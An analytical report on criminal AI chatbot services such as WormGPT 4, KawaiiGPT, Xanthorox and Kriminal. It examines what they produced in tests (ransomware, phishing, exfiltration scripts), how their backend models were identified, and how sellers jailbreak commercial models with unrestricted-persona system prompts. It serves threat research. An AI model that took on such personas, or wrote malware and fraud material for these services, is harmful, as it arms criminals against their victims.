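| Ransom note | A sample note | No | The note maximises fear and compliance |
| Phishing and business email compromise | No sample | No | Messages convincingly imitate executives and suppliers, and are far more likely to get past filters and readers |

For the encryption test, the researchers asked for a script that would lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer. Unit 42 says the tool instantly returned one written in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. The script used AES-256, a standard encryption method. It searched the whole main drive by default, but the user could change the file type and search location.

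Unit 42 calls this script "functional" in the body of the report but "rudimentary" in the screenshot caption. Both could be true, since a very simple program can still encrypt files. But "functional" suggests that somebody ran the script, and the report describes no test, with or without security software. The researchers may have run it without saying so, or they may have read the code and judged that it would work, as experienced programmers often can with a short script. The only claim that the script is "fully functional" comes from the chatbot's reply, which is weak evidence because language models routinely describe broken code in the same terms.

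A useful trial would run the script on an ordinary office computer with up-to-date protection, count how many files it encrypted before something stopped it, and check whether the attacker could decrypt them. Victims have less reason to pay if they don't expect to get their files back. Unit 42 reports neither result and doesn't explain how the script handles the encryption key. Ransomware gangs also need a way into the network and enough access to reach important files, and a script that encrypts PDFs doesn't provide either.

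The exfiltration component would send data out through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Unit 42 describes it as support for a command-and-control server, the computer from which an attacker directs malware, and takes it as a sign that the tool focuses on profit-driven crime. One answer is weak evidence for that, because a general-purpose model could well add the feature without any special focus on crime. Many ransomware gangs steal data before encrypting it, and the model could have learned this from public write-ups of their attacks, which describe it at length. Unit 42 also doesn't report setting up a server and checking that stolen files would arrive.

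The ransom note gave victims 72 hours to pay before the price doubled, and claimed "military-grade encryption". The free tool KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 tested separately, produced a note with the same deadline and encryption claim. Both tools were probably reproducing a familiar kind of text. Writing the note is the easiest part of an extortion attempt, since a criminal can copy one from an earlier attack. The note therefore adds little to the evidence about WormGPT 4's capability, although it confirms that the tool complied with an openly criminal request.

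Unit 42 says that WormGPT 4's phishing messages avoid the grammatical errors and awkward phrasing that used to give fraudulent emails away, and can persuasively imitate a chief executive or a trusted supplier. The fluency is believable, because every recent language model writes fluent business English. Unit 42 also claims that these messages are "far more likely" to get past filters and human readers, but its report includes no comparison to support this. Information Security Media Group's *Hacking as a Prompt* makes a stronger claim, that the output passes filters and human review "at rates exceeding traditional attacks", but it gives no rates. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with the services of 2023, readers spotted the machine-written phishing emails more often than the older ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result may not hold for WormGPT 4, but it shows why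 fluency alone doesn't establish the claim.

In April 2026 SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, described buying access from a site using the WormGPT name. Its researchers paid in cryptocurrency, dealt first with a bot and then with a human operator who spoke poor English, and had access through Telegram within about an hour. The tool wrote a keylogger, a program that records what somebody types, and adapted it to Apple computers on request. SOCRadar noted that the first version was a script anyone could easily find on the web. The tool also produced a working imitation of Google's sign-in page.

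The researchers then asked for ransomware. SOCRadar's verdict on whether the code worked was "Hardly, but it's a decent attempt". It suggested that the code could serve as a starting point, but didn't explain what was wrong with it. The service sold several versions at different prices and may not have been WormGPT 4, so the test can't settle whether Unit 42's script worked. The test does show that a tool of this kind can readily produce code that looks like ransomware but barely functions. Some coverage of Unit 42's report was much less cautious. Techzine wrote that a request to lock PDF files produced "working code within seconds", and TechRadar said that both tools were "being actively used in various attacks", although Unit 42 had described no attack.

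### Easily detected code and plain-language requests

The report warns that defenders can no longer count on sloppy code to reveal a threat. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 was more restrained. He acknowledged that most generated malware is easy to detect, and joked to CyberScoop that the concern was not "AI lasers dropping malware in our networks". If he is right about detection, losing sloppy code as a clue matters less than the report implies.

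Piazza told Information Security Media Group that the results were poor because generative AI is "just a complicated copy/paste capability". Piazza said the code it writes resembles samples that security products already recognise, whereas people can find new ways to disguise code and new routes into a network. This oversimplifies language models, which often write code that matches no existing file. Lin and colleagues found that much of the output of the 2023 services passed a scan by many antivirus products.

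The better explanation is that modern security software also monitors what a program does. A script that suddenly encrypts thousands of documents is suspicious even if its code is original. Unit 42's later study of AI-linked malware similarly concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

Piazza thinks criminals benefit most from being able to ask for help, such as with finding other computers on a network, without knowing the technical vocabulary. This is easier than searching a hacking forum, where a beginner has to know what to search for. But language models in general offer this benefit, and mainstream assistants understand plain requests at least as well. Many of these questions also look innocent. Network administrators need to find the computers on their networks too, so a mainstream assistant would probably answer without a jailbreak. A malicious LLM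 is most useful when the request is plainly criminal, such as one for a ransom note.

Piazza expected both WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT to gain users, and told Information Security Media Group that they served different kinds of user and that neither was necessarily riskier. Unit 42 judged in its report that WormGPT 4's scripts were more optimised than KawaiiGPT's. If most such code is easily detected, that difference may not matter much against a protected network.

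### The undisclosed backend model

The first WormGPT was already a subscription service, reportedly running on a fine-tuned model, and WormGPT 4's developers will not say whether their model is more than a jailbreak. These details, from Unit 42's own report, give reason to doubt its claim that the revived brand marks an evolution from simple jailbroken models to commercial, specialised tools. TechNadu's *The Rise of Malicious AIs* presented the release as a sign that AI "is now being purpose-built for offensive operations", but nothing Unit 42 published about WormGPT 4 establishes that anyone built a model for that purpose.

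It is hard to say what the tests measured without knowing the backend model. If the seller was passing requests to a commercial model, the encryption script mostly shows what that model can do once someone bypasses its refusals, and the seller would have contributed the jailbreak and the payment page. If the seller had trained a model on malware, the script would show what a small criminal team can build, which would be more worrying.

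The results may also go out of date quickly, because the seller could replace the backend model overnight without telling customers. The service could improve sharply if the seller found a way to jailbreak a stronger model, or get worse if an AI company closed the seller's account. Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4 in autumn 2025 at the latest, so its results can't show what the same subscription delivered a year later.

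If WormGPT 4 were a wrapper around an AI company's model, customers' requests would go through the seller to that company, which might keep records and could hand them to the police. If the seller ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would receive the requests, but customers would still have to entrust a record of their planned crimes to an anonymous criminal.

Lin and colleagues' study of services from 2023 showed that outsiders can sometimes identify a backend model from network traffic or the style of its answers. Unit 42 does not report trying either method on WormGPT 4. Rapid7 says that modern WormGPT variants are often wrappers that use special system prompts to get around the safeguards of xAI's Grok or Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, but it offers no evidence about WormGPT 4 in particular. Still, eight of the nine services that Lin and colleagues tested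 ran on OpenAI's models, and WormGPT 4 also seems most likely to be a wrapper of some sort.

### Calls for action and what followed

Unit 42 wants governments to develop standards that address the spread of malicious models and improve the security of models in general, for example through regular audits. An anonymous seller on Telegram will not submit to an audit. But if WormGPT 4 is a wrapper around another company's model, audits might still help indirectly by pushing that company to notice jailbreaks and close abusive accounts sooner.

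Unit 42 urges researchers to confront organised, for-profit sellers, citing WormGPT 4's subscription model, and calls for international collaboration against the services these sellers use to make money. The report doesn't name those services, but for a business like WormGPT 4 they would presumably include cryptocurrency exchanges, web hosts and Telegram. Researchers can trace payments and report accounts, but they can't seize servers or arrest anyone, so they would need help from companies, courts and the police.

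Another AI crime service has since faced similar action. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes EvilTokens, which helped criminals take over accounts, analyse the contents of stolen inboxes and choose the most profitable fraud. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a cybersecurity non-profit for the health sector, sued in a US federal court and used the lawsuit to dismantle the platform in September 2026. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, who Microsoft alleged were operators. Both were released on bail while the investigation continued.

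EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month. If the monthly charge began at once, the first year cost $7,500, about 43 times the price of WormGPT 4's annual plan. EvilTokens also handled several steps of a fraud, while the tests of WormGPT 4 show only a chatbot writing text and code. The case shows that a lawsuit and a police investigation can reach the people behind a Telegram subscription, but people may not go to the same trouble over a $50 chatbot with no documented victims.

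No takedown, arrest or closure involving WormGPT 4 appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. In June, Rapid7 still named it among the copycats saturating the market, which suggests but doesn't prove that it was on sale then.

Telegram has been removing more criminal channels, and *Telegram's Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning*, by Check Point, calls the effort real and sustained. But Check Point, which sells monitoring of such channels, also says criminals adapt, and it recommends tracing the network around a channel instead of relying on Telegram to close it. Corem (2026), a Check Point executive, wrote in March that Telegram remained the dominant hub for criminal communication. Closing WormGPT 4's channel would still have left its website open.

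The WormGPT name has also been used to attack would-be criminals. OSV's *MAL-2026-13466* (2026), an entry added to a public database of software threats in August 2026, describes a package that posed as a command-line version of WormGPT. Running the package in any way, even to display its help text, silently installed a program that connected the user's computer to an attacker's server. The entry does not link the package to the sellers of WormGPT 4.

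## KawaiiGPT, free on GitHub

KawaiiGPT is free and does many of the same jobs as WormGPT 4, whose plans start at $50 a month. Unit 42 reports that it was first seen in July 2025 and had reached version 2.5 when Unit 42 examined it that autumn. Its web page has a 2023 copyright date in the footer, but nothing else suggests that the tool is that old. The maker distributed it on GitHub and ran a Telegram channel for its users.

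KawaiiGPT is a command-line program, so the user types requests and reads answers in a text window. In Unit 42's tests, it often took less than five minutes to set up on most versions of Linux. Unit 42 says this lowers the skill a user needs, which is true compared with finding, installing and running a language model on one's own. But WormGPT 4 is easier still, because its customers only have to open a website or Telegram. KawaiiGPT seems best suited to people with a little technical experience who don't want to send money to an anonymous seller.

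### The persona and the "pentesting" label

KawaiiGPT's web page introduces it as "Your Sadistic Cyber Pentesting Waifu". "Kawaii" is Japanese for "cute", and "waifu" is internet slang for a fictional woman, usually from anime, to whom a fan is devoted. The tool's answers often open with "Owo! okay! here you go..." before the phishing email or script. Unit 42 sees the persona as an attempt to hide malicious intent, but it hides that intent poorly, since the page calls the tool "sadistic" and also uses the slogan "Where Cuteness Meets Cyber Offense".

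The persona is more likely branding. WormGPT 4 has a red and black website and a chatbot that offered Unit 42's researchers "digital destruction", so a cute persona helps KawaiiGPT stand out. A few lines in a system prompt can give any chatbot either persona, so neither is evidence of a specially built model.

The more important term, "pentesting", is short for penetration testing, in which the owner of a system hires people to break into it and report the weaknesses they find. Testers scan networks, send fake phishing emails to staff and move from machine to machine, much as criminals do. The main legal difference is the owner's permission, which a chatbot cannot verify. The label therefore lets the maker present the software as a lawful tool and leave the blame for any crime with the user. Rafael Morais used a similar defence for the first WormGPT.

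This kind of marketing is common. CyberScoop reports that sellers of underground AI tools advertise them either openly for hacking or as dual-use tools for penetration testing. Some uncensored models are meant for legitimate security work. WhiteRabbitNeo, which Cisco Talos examined, is aimed at corporate security teams, but it too will readily write phishing emails.

It is hard to tell from KawaiiGPT's functions whether it is a tool for security testing or for crime. In an example its maker posted on Telegram, the request was to scan an "AP", presumably a wireless access point, and exploit it. Either a tester working for a client or a criminal might do that. A professional tester would also want a record of every action and a way to keep the tool away from systems the client had excluded. Unit 42 mentions no such features, although it doesn't say that it looked for them.

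### Four requests and what they leave to the attacker

KawaiiGPT complied with all four requests that Unit 42 describes. The report includes a screenshot of each answer but shows only the beginning of the two scripts. It doesn't describe sending the email to anyone or running either script against a target.

| Request | Skill the answer replaces | What the attacker must already have |
|---|---|---|
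| A phishing email from a fake bank | Writing fluent, official-sounding English | Victims' addresses, a way to send the email, a fake website, a way to profit from card details |
| A script for lateral movement from a Linux computer | Programming a remote login | A position on the network, another computer within reach, valid credentials for it |
| A script that emails out messages stored on a Windows computer | Programming a file search and automatic sending | The ability to run code on that computer, permission to read the files, a mailbox to receive them |
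| A ransom note | Composing a threat and payment instructions | Files already encrypted, a way to decrypt them, a cryptocurrency wallet |

The phishing email had the subject line "Urgent: Verify Your Account Information" and a link to a page that would ask for card details and a date of birth. Unit 42 calls this spear phishing but describes nothing tailored to a particular person. Its example link has the word "fake" in the address, so an attacker would at least have to change that.

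Unit 42 calls such lures "highly deceptive" but has not tested them on readers. An urgent demand for account details is one of the oldest formulas in phishing, and most readers in Lin and colleagues' experiment recognised similar emails generated by the 2023 services. A well-written message still helps a criminal who writes poor English, though they could also copy a genuine email from the bank.

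The lateral movement script uses SSH, a standard way for administrators to log in to another computer and run commands on it. The script logs in as a legitimate user and gives the attacker a remote command session. Unit 42 argues that this spares the attacker from learning how SSH works. That saves little effort, because most Linux systems come with a program that opens the same kind of session with one typed line. Getting the password or key is usually harder, and the script doesn't help with that.

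Unit 42 lists what the attacker could do next, including gaining higher permissions, installing backdoors and collecting sensitive files. But the script only passes commands to the other computer. The attacker must either know which commands to send or ask KawaiiGPT again, and its answer may not suit that machine. Information Security Media Group includes a script like this, with remote access "in under a minute", among the benefits sellers advertise. A minute may be enough to generate the script, but the attacker also needs time to get into the network and obtain the credentials.

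The exfiltration script searches a Windows computer for individually saved emails and sends them to the attacker as attachments. The script is written in Python, which Windows doesn't include, so the attacker would have to install Python or package the script in another form. The search might also find little, because many offices keep their mail on a server or in other file formats.

Unit 42 supports its claim of "immediate functionality" by pointing out that the script loads the components and defines the functions it needs, but a broken program can do both. Unit 42 also considers the method stealthy, because the script uses Python's ordinary email component and so blends in with normal traffic. This is doubtful, because a company's network monitoring would show an employee's computer contacting an outside mail server and sending many attachments, which is suspicious whatever component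 produced them. Unit 42 expects a novice to be able to add compression, encryption or smaller transfers to get past simple controls, but it also says that this takes some experience with Python.

The ransom note included instructions for buying bitcoin from an online exchange or a bitcoin ATM and sending it to the attacker's wallet. Unit 42 concludes from this that even novices could deploy "a complete ransomware operation" and concentrate on breaking in. That conclusion is much too strong, because Unit 42 shows an encryption script from WormGPT 4 but none from KawaiiGPT. Without one, the victim could ignore the note and open the files as usual.

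The four answers also don't fit together into one attack. The phishing email collects bank card details, which wouldn't get anyone into a company's network. The lateral movement script was written for Linux and the exfiltration script for Windows. Unit 42 warns in its conclusion about the ability to generate "a full attack chain" quickly, but these tests produced pieces of several different attacks. KawaiiGPT might well supply the missing pieces on request, but someone would still have to choose them, connect them and work out what went wrong when one failed.

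Evidence from other AI tools suggests that this remaining work is an obstacle for beginners. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompts that attackers left behind on computers running AI applications, such as the coding agent Claude Code. Novices managed to create malicious tools, but with limited capabilities and success, while advanced users got sophisticated and complex results. If beginners struggled even with these applications, KawaiiGPT's simple scripts are unlikely to have made up for their lack of skill.

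### Which model answers

The maker presents KawaiiGPT as a custom-built model and denies that it is a jailbroken version of somebody else's, a claim that Unit 42 left open and CyberScoop doubted. The most specific answer comes from two TrendAI researchers. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, call KawaiiGPT an API wrapper that relies on commercial models such as DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Kimi-K2, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

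They give KawaiiGPT only a few sentences, however, and don't explain how they identified the models. No researcher appears to have published an inspection of the code with a stated method. SourcePulse's *KawaiiGPT*, an automatically generated listing of a later copy, names the same three models in the same order, so both accounts may come from the project's own description. If so, they amount to one source, though a fairly good one, because a maker who boasts of a custom model has little reason to invent a list of other companies' models.

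Unit 42's screenshots also suggest that KawaiiGPT is a wrapper. In a weekly update on Telegram, the maker summarised the project's running costs and mentioned current developments involving "Grok / Claude", the models of xAI and Anthropic. The maker may have been adding them as backend models or using them for something else, such as writing code. The running costs are stronger evidence, because if the model ran on users' own computers, each additional user would cost the maker almost nothing. The maker also reported how many people used the tool each week, which would be difficult unless the program contacted a server.

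The visible files on GitHub included a Python program, a list of the components it needs, a licence and an introduction. None of these contains model parameters, but the program could have downloaded them during installation. The short setup time makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ciancaglini and Sancho mention an experimental ransomware program that downloads an 11-gigabyte model. Downloading a file of that size in five minutes requires a connection of about 290 megabits per second, which is fast but not unusual.

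KawaiiGPT is very probably a wrapper around other companies' models. Unit 42 could have checked this more easily than for WormGPT 4, because it had the program on its own computers. The researchers could have watched where the program sent its requests, even if the maker had scrambled the code. The report doesn't mention any such attempt.

As with WormGPT 4, the test results therefore probably reflect the backend model more than the maker's work, and Unit 42 doesn't say which model answered. When Unit 42 says that WormGPT 4 wrote more optimised scripts than KawaiiGPT, it may be comparing the models of two legitimate AI companies.

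### Local software and local models

KawaiiGPT is a wrapper, meaning that users download only a chat program and the model stays on a company's computers. People can easily mistake it for a local model because they start it on their own computer. A local model's parameters are stored on the user's disk, and the user's processor does the calculations. Users can tell the two apart by disconnecting from the internet after installation, since only a local model will still answer.

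A wrapper can run on an old laptop because the model itself runs on remote servers. Kimi-K2 has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, whereas the model reportedly behind the first WormGPT had six billion. Relying on a remote model probably explains how a free tool could be set up in minutes and still write competent code. It also makes the tool less private, because prompts leave the user's computer, although someone planning a crime with KawaiiGPT might believe that the conversation stayed there.

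The distinction also affects Unit 42's advice to AI developers. Unit 42 argues that KawaiiGPT's existence "proves that open-source availability must be paired with inherent safety mechanisms". This confuses open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, with an open-weight model. If KawaiiGPT is a wrapper, its maker published a chat program, and anyone could delete a safety mechanism from it in a text editor. The useful safeguards would be those of the companies that run the models.

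How well those safeguards work depends on the model. Google controls access to Gemini, so it can cut off a wrapper. DeepSeek and Kimi-K2 are open-weight models as well as commercial services, so if their developers blocked KawaiiGPT, its maker could look for another company that hosts the same models.

The later copy would be harder to block than a simple wrapper. According to SourcePulse, it sends requests through Pollinations, an intermediary that gives programs access to several models, and avoids needing official API keys by using a reverse-engineered version of its interface. A key identifies the customer, so a company normally knows whom to charge and whom to cut off. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe withdrawing a key as effectively a kill switch for malware that sends requests to an AI model. With no key to withdraw, Pollinations would have to recognise KawaiiGPT's traffic in some other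 way or block this method of access for everyone.

This arrangement would also explain how the copy can be free, since somebody else pays for the computing. It isn't clear whether the version Unit 42 tested worked the same way. Its maker reported running costs, which suggests that the maker paid for at least some of the computing.

### Five hundred users, not five hundred developers

According to Unit 42's report, KawaiiGPT's maker claimed more than 500 registered users. Information Security Media Group reported this correctly, but CyberScoop mistakenly described a community of around 500 developers who updated and adjusted the tool, and Digital Watch repeated the error as around 500 contributors. CyberScoop may have assumed that the users of an open-source tool also help to write it, but most people who download free software never change its code.

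The mistake makes the project sound much more formidable than it was. Five hundred developers could repair a broken jailbreak within hours and carry on if the original maker were arrested. Unit 42 describes a much looser kind of participation, in which users could share tips and request features on a Telegram channel, and doesn't say how many people had contributed code.

Even the correct figure comes from the maker, who had an obvious interest in making the tool look popular. The maker also claimed several hundred active users a week, which would be a remarkably high share of about 500 registrations for a free program. That claim may be accurate, or the maker may have overcounted.

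Unit 42 itself saw 180 members in KawaiiGPT's Telegram channel in early November 2025, compared with 571 in WormGPT 4's. Channel membership is the only measure of audience available for both tools. Unit 42 nevertheless calls KawaiiGPT's approach "highly effective in attracting a loyal user base". A following of 180 is very small for a free product available to anyone with an internet connection, though it may be a reasonable start for a project about four months old.

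### GitHub's rules and the later copy

The "pentesting" label is particularly useful on GitHub, which explicitly permits dual-use security work. GitHub set out this policy in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), after a month of public discussion. Security researchers need to share attack code to study it and test defences against it, and a ban would probably hurt them more than it would hurt criminals, who can publish elsewhere.

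GitHub forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as to deliver malicious programs to victims or control computers that attackers have taken over. As far as anyone has reported, KawaiiGPT's repository does neither. People choose to download the program, and any attack happens elsewhere. GitHub's definition of technical harm also applies only where there was "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose" before the abuse. KawaiiGPT's maker gives it an explicit dual-use purpose by calling it a penetration-testing assistant.

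GitHub can still act against a dual-use project that is being actively and widely abused. The Hacker News (2021) reported that GitHub may put the content behind a login or, as a last resort, disable or remove it. Nobody appears to have documented such abuse of KawaiiGPT, so Unit 42's report alone would be a weak basis for removal under this rule.

GitHub has a separate, stricter policy on AI tools. It bans projects that encourage the use of language models to create sexual material involving children, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including its marketing, its documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give. The policy doesn't cover fraud or malware. If GitHub extended it to hacking assistants, a slogan with the word "sadistic" would count against the maker, but the change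 could also affect legitimate security projects that advertise themselves with similar bravado.

It is unclear whether the original repository was still available in December 2026. Neither GitHub nor the maker seems to have announced its removal. The copy that SourcePulse listed in April 2026 was about a month old and under a different account. The original maker may have moved to that account, perhaps after a removal, or someone else may have republished the code.

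The copy had 831 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. That is more than the number of registered users the original maker had claimed, but people can star a program without running it, and project owners can buy fake stars. Still, the copy suggests that removing one repository wouldn't have made KawaiiGPT disappear. Using a copy from an unknown account is also risky, because whoever republished the code could have added malicious code to it. The fake WormGPT package of August 2026 shows that attackers target people looking for these tools.

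## Services that ran on commercial models: two WormGPT variants, Xanthorox and Kriminal

Nobody has published a full investigation of the models behind WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, but researchers have examined several similar services more closely. Each relied on models from legitimate AI companies, whatever its seller claimed. The evidence ranges from a chatbot's output about its underlying model to leaked source code.

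| Service | Backend model | Main evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT bot sold by "keanu" | Grok | The bot's own answer | Fairly high |
| WormGPT bot sold by "xzin0vich" | Mixtral | A system prompt that names the model | Fairly high |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and other companies' models | Google's investigation, remarks by the creator | High for Gemini |
| Kriminal | Grok, possibly Claude | The website's code, the bot's own answer | High for Grok, low for Claude |
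| A later service named WormGPT | Mistral-7B | Leaked source code | High |

### The two WormGPT bots

*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), written for the security company Cato Networks, examined two chatbots whose sellers used the WormGPT name but had no known connection with the original. A seller called xzin0vich advertised one on BreachForums on 26 October 2024, and another called keanu advertised the second there on 25 February 2025. Both gave customers access through Telegram. The channel for xzin0vich's bot had about 7,500 members, roughly 13 times as many as Unit 42 later counted for WormGPT 4.

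It isn't clear what either bot cost. Information Security Buzz says the sellers offered subscriptions and one-time payments but deliberately kept the prices vague. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* gives a typical range of €60 to €100 a month for later tools of this kind. However, Simonovich's study gives those figures in its history of the 2023 WormGPT, so they aren't evidence of what the two new bots cost.

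Simonovich got access to both and got each to write a phishing email and a PowerShell script that would collect credentials from a Windows 11 computer. The study doesn't report running the scripts and focuses mainly on which models wrote them.

A Telegram bot hides its backend model fairly well because the customer's device exchanges data only with Telegram. Lin and colleagues had watched the traffic to the model when studying websites. Simonovich couldn't do that with the bots, and instead used jailbreaks to make them produce information about themselves.

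The bot that keanu sold answered that it ran on xAI's Grok. Simonovich extracted its system prompt a few days later, and a different one a few days after that. The seller had tried to add instructions against revealing the prompt, but these evidently didn't work. Both sellers got around their model's refusals mainly with a system prompt that told the model to play an unrestricted character.

A chatbot's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence, because the answer comes from its training data or its system prompt. Some models name the wrong company because they were trained on conversations with a rival's chatbot. But a model that misidentified itself would more likely have named ChatGPT, which people discuss far more often than Grok, and keanu had no obvious reason to put xAI's name in the system prompt. The identification is probably right, although Simonovich states without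 qualification that the seller uses xAI's API, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports.

The evidence that xzin0vich's bot ran on Mistral's Mixtral is stronger. Its system prompt told it not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", and whoever wrote the prompt presumably knew which model it was for. Simonovich considered whether the line was left over from an earlier version or planted to mislead, but assessed "with high confidence" that the model was Mixtral.

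Part of that confidence came from technical details that the bot disclosed. Mixtral contains several sets of parameters, called experts, and uses only two of them for each fragment of text. The bot gave that number correctly, but this is weak evidence because Mistral published Mixtral's design. Any model trained later could repeat the number, whereas the first Mixtral was finished before the design was published. The line in the system prompt is much stronger evidence.

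Simonovich also thought somebody had probably fine-tuned this bot on criminal material, but offered no evidence. The system prompt would be enough to explain how the bot behaved.

If keanu was using xAI's API, xAI could see the requests and close the account. Mixtral is an open-weight model, so xzin0vich could have run it on rented computers without sending Mistral anything. The study mentions no response from either company.

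CyberScoop describes tools sold under the WormGPT name as usually "cobbled together" from open-source models and other software. Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems told The Record that Cato had found only a small fraction of the uncensored models on the dark web, which he said number in the hundreds and include several based on DeepSeek. That number is believable if it includes wrappers, since a seller can make a new wrapper by writing a new system prompt.

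### Xanthorox

Xanthorox came onto the market in early 2025, advertised as the "Killer of WormGPT and all EvilGPT variants". Its developers claimed to have built a system of several models that ran entirely on their own servers. SlashNext, which had tested the first WormGPT, described Xanthorox that April in a post that Security Boulevard syndicated as *Xanthorox AI* (2025).

According to SC Media's *AI tool for cybercrime claims advanced capabilities without jailbreaks*, the developer denied relying on ChatGPT, Claude or Meta's open-weight Llama models. The products included models for programming, images and reasoning, along with a voice mode. Building any one of these would have been ambitious for a small criminal team.

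Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* found that Xanthorox appeared to be a one-person business. Its anonymous creator had a GitHub page, a YouTube channel, a Gmail address and a Telegram channel, and sold access for cryptocurrency through the chat service Discord. Nobody the magazine interviewed could confirm that Xanthorox was the first AI built from scratch for crime.

The creator had told Telegram followers about struggling with limited hardware while using versions of Claude and DeepSeek. Using Claude contradicts the advertising, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters, so nobody else can run it on a private server. DeepSeek is open-weight, so the creator may have been running a copy of it, which would explain the complaints about hardware.

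A month's access to Xanthorox cost $200 at first and later $300. When Scientific American published its article, the creator had sold at least 13 subscriptions. The Telegram channel had just over 600 followers. Yael Kishon of the threat intelligence company KELA had seen no discussion of Xanthorox on other crime forums and wasn't sure that the tool was very active.

Xanthorox's creator at first reacted to publicity much as the people behind the first WormGPT had. In March 2025 the creator called the work educational, and in April expressed fear about the media attention and described Xanthorox as a "proof of concept". Soon afterwards the creator boasted about the coverage and posted screenshots of payments. A new online shop cited SlashNext's post as though it were an endorsement.

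Daniel Kelley, who wrote that post, told Scientific American that Xanthorox was more effective than WormGPT and FraudGPT. This is a low standard, since no researcher is known to have got FraudGPT to work. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, was impressed that Xanthorox appeared to contain several expert systems that checked one another's output, a feature Ellis hadn't seen in earlier criminal AI.

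The magazine had only the creator's claims and screen recordings to judge by. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tried the tool for TrendAI and concluded in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* that criminals could use the code it generated as it was or as a foundation for more damaging schemes. Xanthorox was therefore a real product, though not necessarily a custom model.

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that Xanthorox was "not a custom AI" and ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Google's Gemini model. Its maker had combined these with free software such as LibreChat and Open WebUI, which provide chat interfaces, and Hexstrike AI, which lets models operate security-testing tools. The connections used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other programs.

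This may explain what Ellis noticed, since several commercial models with ready-made tools can look like a team of specialist AIs even if the seller has trained none of them. The combination could still be useful to criminals, because a model that can operate tools can do more than one that only writes text. But most of the capability would come from the companies and volunteers who made the models and tools.

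Google doesn't explain how it recognised Xanthorox, but it found accounts and projects associated with the service, and a provider can check these against internal records that outside researchers don't have. Google disabled everything it identified, including projects in AI Studio, its service for building software with Gemini. It doesn't name the other commercial products or say whether Xanthorox carried on without Gemini.

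Xanthorox seems typical of the market. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that by the end of 2025 the trade was consolidating around lasting businesses that sold jailbroken access to commercial models, despite repeated claims of independent models. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise says that attackers struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature ones instead.

### Kriminal

By 2026, buyers didn't need to visit the dark web for such services. ThreatDown (2026), the business security arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, found criminal AI tools that anyone could reach through Google, with login buttons and checkouts like those of legitimate software. A current WormGPT is marketed as an "Ethical Hacking AI". In August ThreatDown published a detailed study of another such service, Kriminal, whose site advertised "No filters, no guardrails".

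ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* lists five plans. The last column here assumes that a customer uses the whole monthly allowance.

| Plan | Price per month | Messages per month | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | $0 |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
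| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Kriminal's customers could also pay 10 cents for a single message, while WormGPT 4 promised unlimited use for one payment. Charging by the message makes sense for a business that pays a supplier for every answer, so the price list was already a hint that Kriminal rented its model. But a seller with its own computers might also charge this way to limit heavy users.

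Kriminal's site advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of about eight messages per user. Ten customers on the Ghost plan could send almost 18,400 messages in a month. If the site's figures are accurate, most users tried Kriminal briefly and few can have used it heavily. ThreatDown nevertheless calls it one of the most popular tools in the criminal market.

Kriminal also sold dossiers on people, compiled from public sources, for 55 to 90 cents each, and charged 12 cents to analyse cryptocurrency transactions. It advertised a code mode that would write exploits without restrictions. Customers could connect the service to programming assistants such as Cursor, because it accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. ThreatDown doesn't report testing whether the exploits worked.

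The Ghost plan added four personas. The code describes them in vague terms, although ThreatDown says that Kriminal's engineers named their criminal intent there. The persona that ThreatDown associates with money laundering offers "financial intelligence", "money flows" and "asset tracing", which fraud investigators also work on. Another offers document analysis and legal interpretation. The persona for "social engineering" (manipulating people) and "identity construction" is harder to explain innocently, but the seller's advertising on a cybercrime network is a more obvious sign of intent.

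Kriminal described itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown checked this claim by reading the JavaScript on Kriminal's website, which is code sent to every visitor's browser. The operators had left a list of their suppliers in the code, with links to the pages where they topped up their accounts.

The list describes xAI as the main engine for all chats and automated tasks. Kriminal used a second supplier, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, for Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. A third, Tavily, provided web searches. The list is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's answer, because the operators apparently used it to manage their bills and had no reason to invent it.

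ThreatDown also questioned the chatbot, which said it was Grok 4, revealed its system prompt and named Tavily as its search provider. ThreatDown calls these answers "suggestive, not evidence", because operators can make a service report whatever they like. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) gives them more weight, treating the Grok link as confirmed by two independent methods.

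That conclusion is reasonable about the provider, but the two methods gave different results for the model. The code lists versions of Grok 3, while the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4. The list may have been out of date, or the chatbot may have misidentified its version.

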